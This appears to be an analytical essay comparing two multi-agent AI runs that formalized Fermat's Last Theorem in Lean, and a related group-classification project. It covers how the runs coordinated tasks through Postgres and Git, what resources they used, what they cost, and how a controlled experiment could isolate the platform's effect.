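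In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published the plan they gave the agents at the start, which drew on 139 papers and books and had 108 milestones. A Chinese press report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), adds that there were about 380 smaller tasks. It credits this division to AxiomProver, the company's multi-agent system, so people may have used the software to draft their plan.

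If the pages were spread evenly, each milestone would cover about 139 pages, slightly more than the two papers by Wiles and Taylor. Each smaller task would cover 39 pages and produce about 113,000 lines of Lean, nearly as much as the whole combinatorics textbook. The tasks were therefore still far too large for one agent to finish in one session, and much of the work still had to be divided during the run.

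The finished project lists 100 milestones and 715 papers and books, so the plan seems to have changed along the way. Errors in the published proof are one possible reason. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the literature, the most serious in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a step in the study of centralizers. According to 虎嗅网, a key claim in John Walter's 1986 argument fails for PSL₂(49), a group of 58,800 elements built from matrices. The group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon then helped the project find another route, which required a new theorem.

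Walter's claim came from the literature but was false, so the agents could not have proved it however well their tasks were managed. They had to recognise that it was false, and experts in the subject helped to replace it. People were more involved in this project than in the August Fermat run as Anthropic describes it. Cureton and colleagues list 31 contributors, of whom eight had a mathematical role and 26 had an engineering role, including four who had both.

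The human mathematicians also had trouble keeping track of what remained. As 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) recounts, Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but one gap remained until a 1,221-page proof filled it in 2004. An open card in a dependency graph would have made such a gap hard to overlook.

In late 2024, a participant on the Lean community's forum had already suggested the classification as a standard challenge for AI. Its arguments need much less machinery than those for Fermat's Last Theorem, but the participant thought the proof was too long for people to formalize. The line counts fit this description, although lines and pages are both crude measures. Axiom's agents wrote about 2,900 lines for each page of the original, compared with 4,300 to 6,500 in the August run if Buzzard's estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 pages is right. A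 theorem with fewer new definitions should also be easier to divide.

### One lead and 999 helpers

In November, Anthropic had Claude prove Fermat's Last Theorem again, without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering the work. Martin describes the run as a toy experiment. A team of 1,000 agents, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, finished in 28.7 hours. It used about two billion output tokens, a third as many as the August team. Its proof was about 1.9 million lines long, a seventh the length of the August proof and slightly shorter than Mathlib.

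One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The prompt told the lead to split the problem into parts and assign them. It told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. The agents had to work out everything else about their organisation.

Each agent had a shell, a file editor, Lean and Mathlib in its own sandbox, without internet access. It also had its own Git branch, a separate line of work in the shared repository. A helper's work went through roughly these steps:

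1. The helper claimed a task in a shared Postgres database.
2. It wrote a proof on its own branch and checked it with Lean.
3. It opened a merge request to add the proof to the main branch.
4. A grader checked the proofs submitted to the main branch.
5. The helper logged the finished work in the database and left notes for the others.

Postgres is a widely used database, and agents gave it commands in SQL, the standard language for such systems. Anthropic chose SQL because it is a general tool, Claude already knows it well, and the database can handle 1,000 agents writing at once. With a table of tasks, for example, a helper could claim number 412 like this:

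```
UPDATE tasks SET owner = 'helper_17'
WHERE id = 412 AND owner IS NULL;
```

The command writes the helper's name into the row only if nobody else's name is there. If two helpers send it at the same moment, Postgres makes one wait. When the second command runs, the task already has an owner, so Postgres reports that no rows changed, and the second helper knows to choose another task.

The agents that wrote the C compiler in February claimed tasks with text files in a Git repository, which worked for 16 agents but would have been awkward for 1,000. Git rejects an agent's update if anyone else has updated the same branch since the agent last fetched it, even if the two changes concern different tasks. The agent then has to fetch the latest version and try again, and the retry can fail for the same reason. In Postgres, agents can claim different tasks at the same time without blocking each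 other.

The database also reduced the lead's work. Over 28.7 hours, the lead had an average of only 103 seconds for each helper, even if it did nothing else, so it could not have followed everyone's work closely. But one SQL command can post hundreds of tasks, and helpers can claim them and read the notes without waiting for the lead to answer. In the project on 26 textbooks, the planner had wrongly stopped assigning work on some difficult theorems as its context filled up. A table of tasks doesn't prevent this, but it leaves a record of unfinished work that other agents can see.

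The main branch may have been a tighter constraint. To reach 1.9 million lines, the agents had to add an average of about 65,000 lines an hour, or about 130 merge requests of 500 lines each. The queue in the earlier example with 121 files could handle only ten an hour, so the team must have merged larger pieces, mostly changed files that little else depended on, or had a much faster way to test changes.

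During the run, automatic systems checked what the agents did, both before their commands ran and afterwards.

### Why one machine was not enough

Anthropic had first tried to run whole teams on one shared machine, which reached its limit at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs exhausted the machine's memory, disk space or processor time and had to stop or restart.

Agents in a Lean project need far more of all three than agents that only write text. An agent has to compile its proof after almost every change, and many proofs make Lean search for a long time. Each agent also needs its own copy of the project, including the files Lean produces when compiling. If 100 agents shared the 96-core machine from the August build equally, each would have about one core and 5 GiB of memory.

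Agents on a shared machine compete for whatever memory is free, which is less predictable than giving each an equal share. Suppose 95 of them use 4 GiB each and the other five start proofs that need 30 GiB each. Together they need 530 GiB, but the machine has only 512. The operating system may then stop some processes, including those of agents that used little memory. When these agents start compiling again, memory can run out again.

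For the 1,000-agent run, Anthropic put each agent's sandbox in its own lightweight virtual machine, which behaves like a small separate computer, so an agent that ran out of memory would stop only its own work. The sandboxes could reach the outside only through a gateway, a program that forwarded their requests to the model, the repository and the database.

The failure at 100 agents thus came from a shortage of hardware, so it does not show that 100 agents are too many to coordinate. The failure also shows that Anthropic's general-purpose harness took some trial and error, just as the August success followed failed attempts with another set-up.

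### What the team started with

The November agents had no researcher to direct them, but they had more written help than the August agents seem to have had:

- 60 statements to prove, consisting of the final theorem and 59 milestones, each with a one-line description in ordinary language
- the definitions that these statements use
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route to the theorem
- 47 lemmas that the August team had already proved
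- 19 automatic reminders to the lead during the run, which gave the time remaining and encouraged it to keep going

The sketch of the route was probably the least valuable. In August, agents recalled whole arguments from papers by Ribet, Mazur and Wiles, so the newer model hardly needed one sentence about them. The reminders were more useful if the lead tended to stop too early. If they were evenly spaced, the lead received one about every hour and a half.

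The definitions must have saved much more work, since agents can postpone proofs but not definitions. In November, the agents could start on all 60 statements at once, although they still had to define any further objects they needed inside the proofs.

The milestones let an agent working on one statement rely on another before anyone had proved it, as Prove2Me had. If Anthropic took the milestones from the August proof, it also knew that each was true and that together they were enough to prove the theorem. The August agents had no such guarantee and had to find out for themselves which of their statements were false.

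How much the 47 lemmas helped is harder to judge. They correspond to less than 0.2% of the 29,511 theorems in the August proof, but one theorem may take two lines and another 7,300. If Anthropic chose the lemmas that had caused the most trouble in August, those lemmas could have saved the new team days of work. It seems fair to say that 1,000 agents proved the theorem again with help from a successful first attempt. That is a weaker result than a proof starting from Mathlib and a one-line goal, but the agents still had to write 1.9 million lines of Lean.

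### The two runs in numbers

If the "dozens" of agents in August were between 24 and 96, the two runs compare as follows:

| | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 24 to 96 | 1,000 |
| Duration in hours | about 264 | 28.7 |
| Agent-hours | 6,300 to 25,300 | 28,700 |
| Output tokens | 6 billion | 2 billion |
| Output tokens per agent | 63 to 250 million | 2 million |
| Output tokens per agent-hour | 240,000 to 950,000 | 70,000 |
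| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 1.9 million |

The November run was about nine times as fast as the August run in wall-clock time, but it used somewhere between 1.1 and 4.5 times as many agent-hours. The agent-hours would be equal only if the August team had had 109 agents.

The November team was nine times as fast because it needed a third of the tokens and produced them three times as fast, at about 19,000 a second compared with 6,300. Only the higher token rate comes from having many agents at work at once, and the newer model, which writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, also contributed to it. The rate rose only threefold even though the team was at least ten times as large.

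The average November agent wrote about 19 tokens a second, which is slow for a current model. It probably spent much of its time waiting for Lean to compile, for a merge or for a task it could do. The average August agent must have written about 66 tokens a second if the team had 96 agents, or 263 if it had 24. Because 263 would be very fast for a large model, the team was probably closer to 96 agents, unless some agents ran several processes at once.

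If a model can take in one million tokens at a time, the average August agent would have filled its context window at least 60 times with its own output alone, and the average November agent would have filled it twice. Each November agent therefore had much less of its own past work to lose track of, although it had 999 other agents to keep up with. Losing track of past work was one of the problems that Prove2Me's graph had eased in August.

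Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the output of the November run would have cost about $80,000, a third of the August figure at the same price. This excludes the cost of input tokens and computers, including 1,000 virtual machines.

The shorter proof is harder to explain than the lower cost. Much of the August proof was generated boilerplate or exact copies of other code, and agents who shared a repository could more easily import each other's lemmas instead of copying them. But even without the boilerplate and copies, the August proof would have nearly 8 million lines, four times as many as the November proof. The newer model may have found shorter arguments, or the supplied definitions and milestones may have led to a more direct proof.

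The November agents also used more than twice as many tokens for each line they kept, about 1,080 compared with 460. They may have thought more carefully about each line, or they may have thrown away more of their work, for example because several helpers had tried the same task.

### Did Prove2Me make the August proof possible?

DAPLab describes Prove2Me as "the platform that made it possible" for Claude to produce the first computer-checked proof of the theorem. The best evidence for this claim is the contrast with the failed attempts. Martin writes that moving to the platform solved the problem that had caused those failures.

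This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the August team would have failed again without Prove2Me or something like it. The model and the harness may have changed too, and even with the same model, a team can fail once and succeed the next time by chance.

The November run shows that Prove2Me is not necessary for a stronger model that has general tools and a good list of statements. Axiom's project supports the same conclusion, since its agents used the company's own system. But neither result shows whether the weaker August model could have managed without the platform.

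The November team also benefited from the platform indirectly. Its 47 lemmas came from a proof that agents had written on Prove2Me. More generally, the team still had some way to do most of the jobs that the platform had done in August:

| Job | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Showing what is still open | Dependency graph | Task records in Postgres |
| Fixing important statements early | Milestones in the shared plan | 60 statements in the prompt |
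| Preventing edits from colliding | Separate files for statements and proofs | Separate Git branches |
| Checking finished work | The platform's server | Lean and a grader on the main branch |
| Passing on what agents have learned | Messages and card descriptions | Notes in Postgres |
| Setting priorities | The agents and a researcher | The lead agent |

So the experiment is evidence that this particular platform is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that such a project can do without a shared record. Unlike the August team, the agents had to build part of that record themselves in an empty database. Their success suggests that the newer model is good at organising a large project, or at least at following a plan that others have made precise.

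The tools also mattered, so the success can't be credited to the model alone. The successful run had 1,000 virtual machines, a database that could handle all the agents and a set of agreed definitions. Anthropic's trouble with 100 agents on one machine shows how much such details can matter.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Between August and November, Anthropic changed the model, the size of the team, the supplied material and the tools. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement, and two of them may have worked only together. Measuring the platform's effect would require changing only the tools.

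The simplest useful design has four kinds of run. The August model and Fable 5.2 would each try the same theorem, in some runs with Prove2Me and in others with Git and Postgres. All four teams would have the same definitions, computers, token limit and number of agents, and the same starting prompt except for instructions about their tools. Kim and colleagues also compared teams with equal budgets, but on much smaller tasks.

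The experiment needs to test both models with and without the platform because the platform may help one model more than the other. Suppose the August model succeeds in eight out of ten runs with Prove2Me and in two out of ten without it, while Fable 5.2 succeeds in nine out of ten either way. DAPLab would then be right about August, and Anthropic would be right that a newer model can do without the platform. Testing only one of the models would support only one of these conclusions.

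One run with Prove2Me and one without would not be enough to tell whether the platform helps. If it had no effect and every run had a 50% chance of success, the chance that the team with the platform succeeded and the other failed would still be 1 in 4. With three runs on each side, the chance that all three succeed with the platform and all three fail without it drops to 1 in 64.

Twelve runs of the full theorem would cost about $960,000 for output tokens alone if each used as many as the November run. The older model would probably need more. A cheaper test could use one large part, such as the case of Mazur's theorem that the August team finished on Day 5. The part should be too large for a single agent to keep in mind, because the experiment is meant to test how well a team copes with such a task.

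The researchers should also record more than success or failure, such as when each milestone passes the grader, how many tokens go into duplicate or abandoned work, and how long agents sit idle. Even if the platform doesn't change the final result, it may save half the tokens or let 50 agents do what would otherwise take 100.

Further runs could test the other changes one at a time. Anthropic could measure the value of the supplied material by repeating the November run with only the final theorem and Mathlib. It could measure the effect of team size by repeating the run with 50 agents and the same number of tokens. If 50 agents used the tokens as efficiently but took longer, the main benefit of 1,000 agents would be speed.

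Fermat's Last Theorem is no longer an ideal subject for such tests. The August proof has been public since 4 September, and any model trained after that date may have learned from it, even if its sandbox has no internet access. A theorem of similar size without a public formal proof would be a fairer choice, but the researchers would have to write the milestones and definitions themselves instead of copying them from a finished proof.
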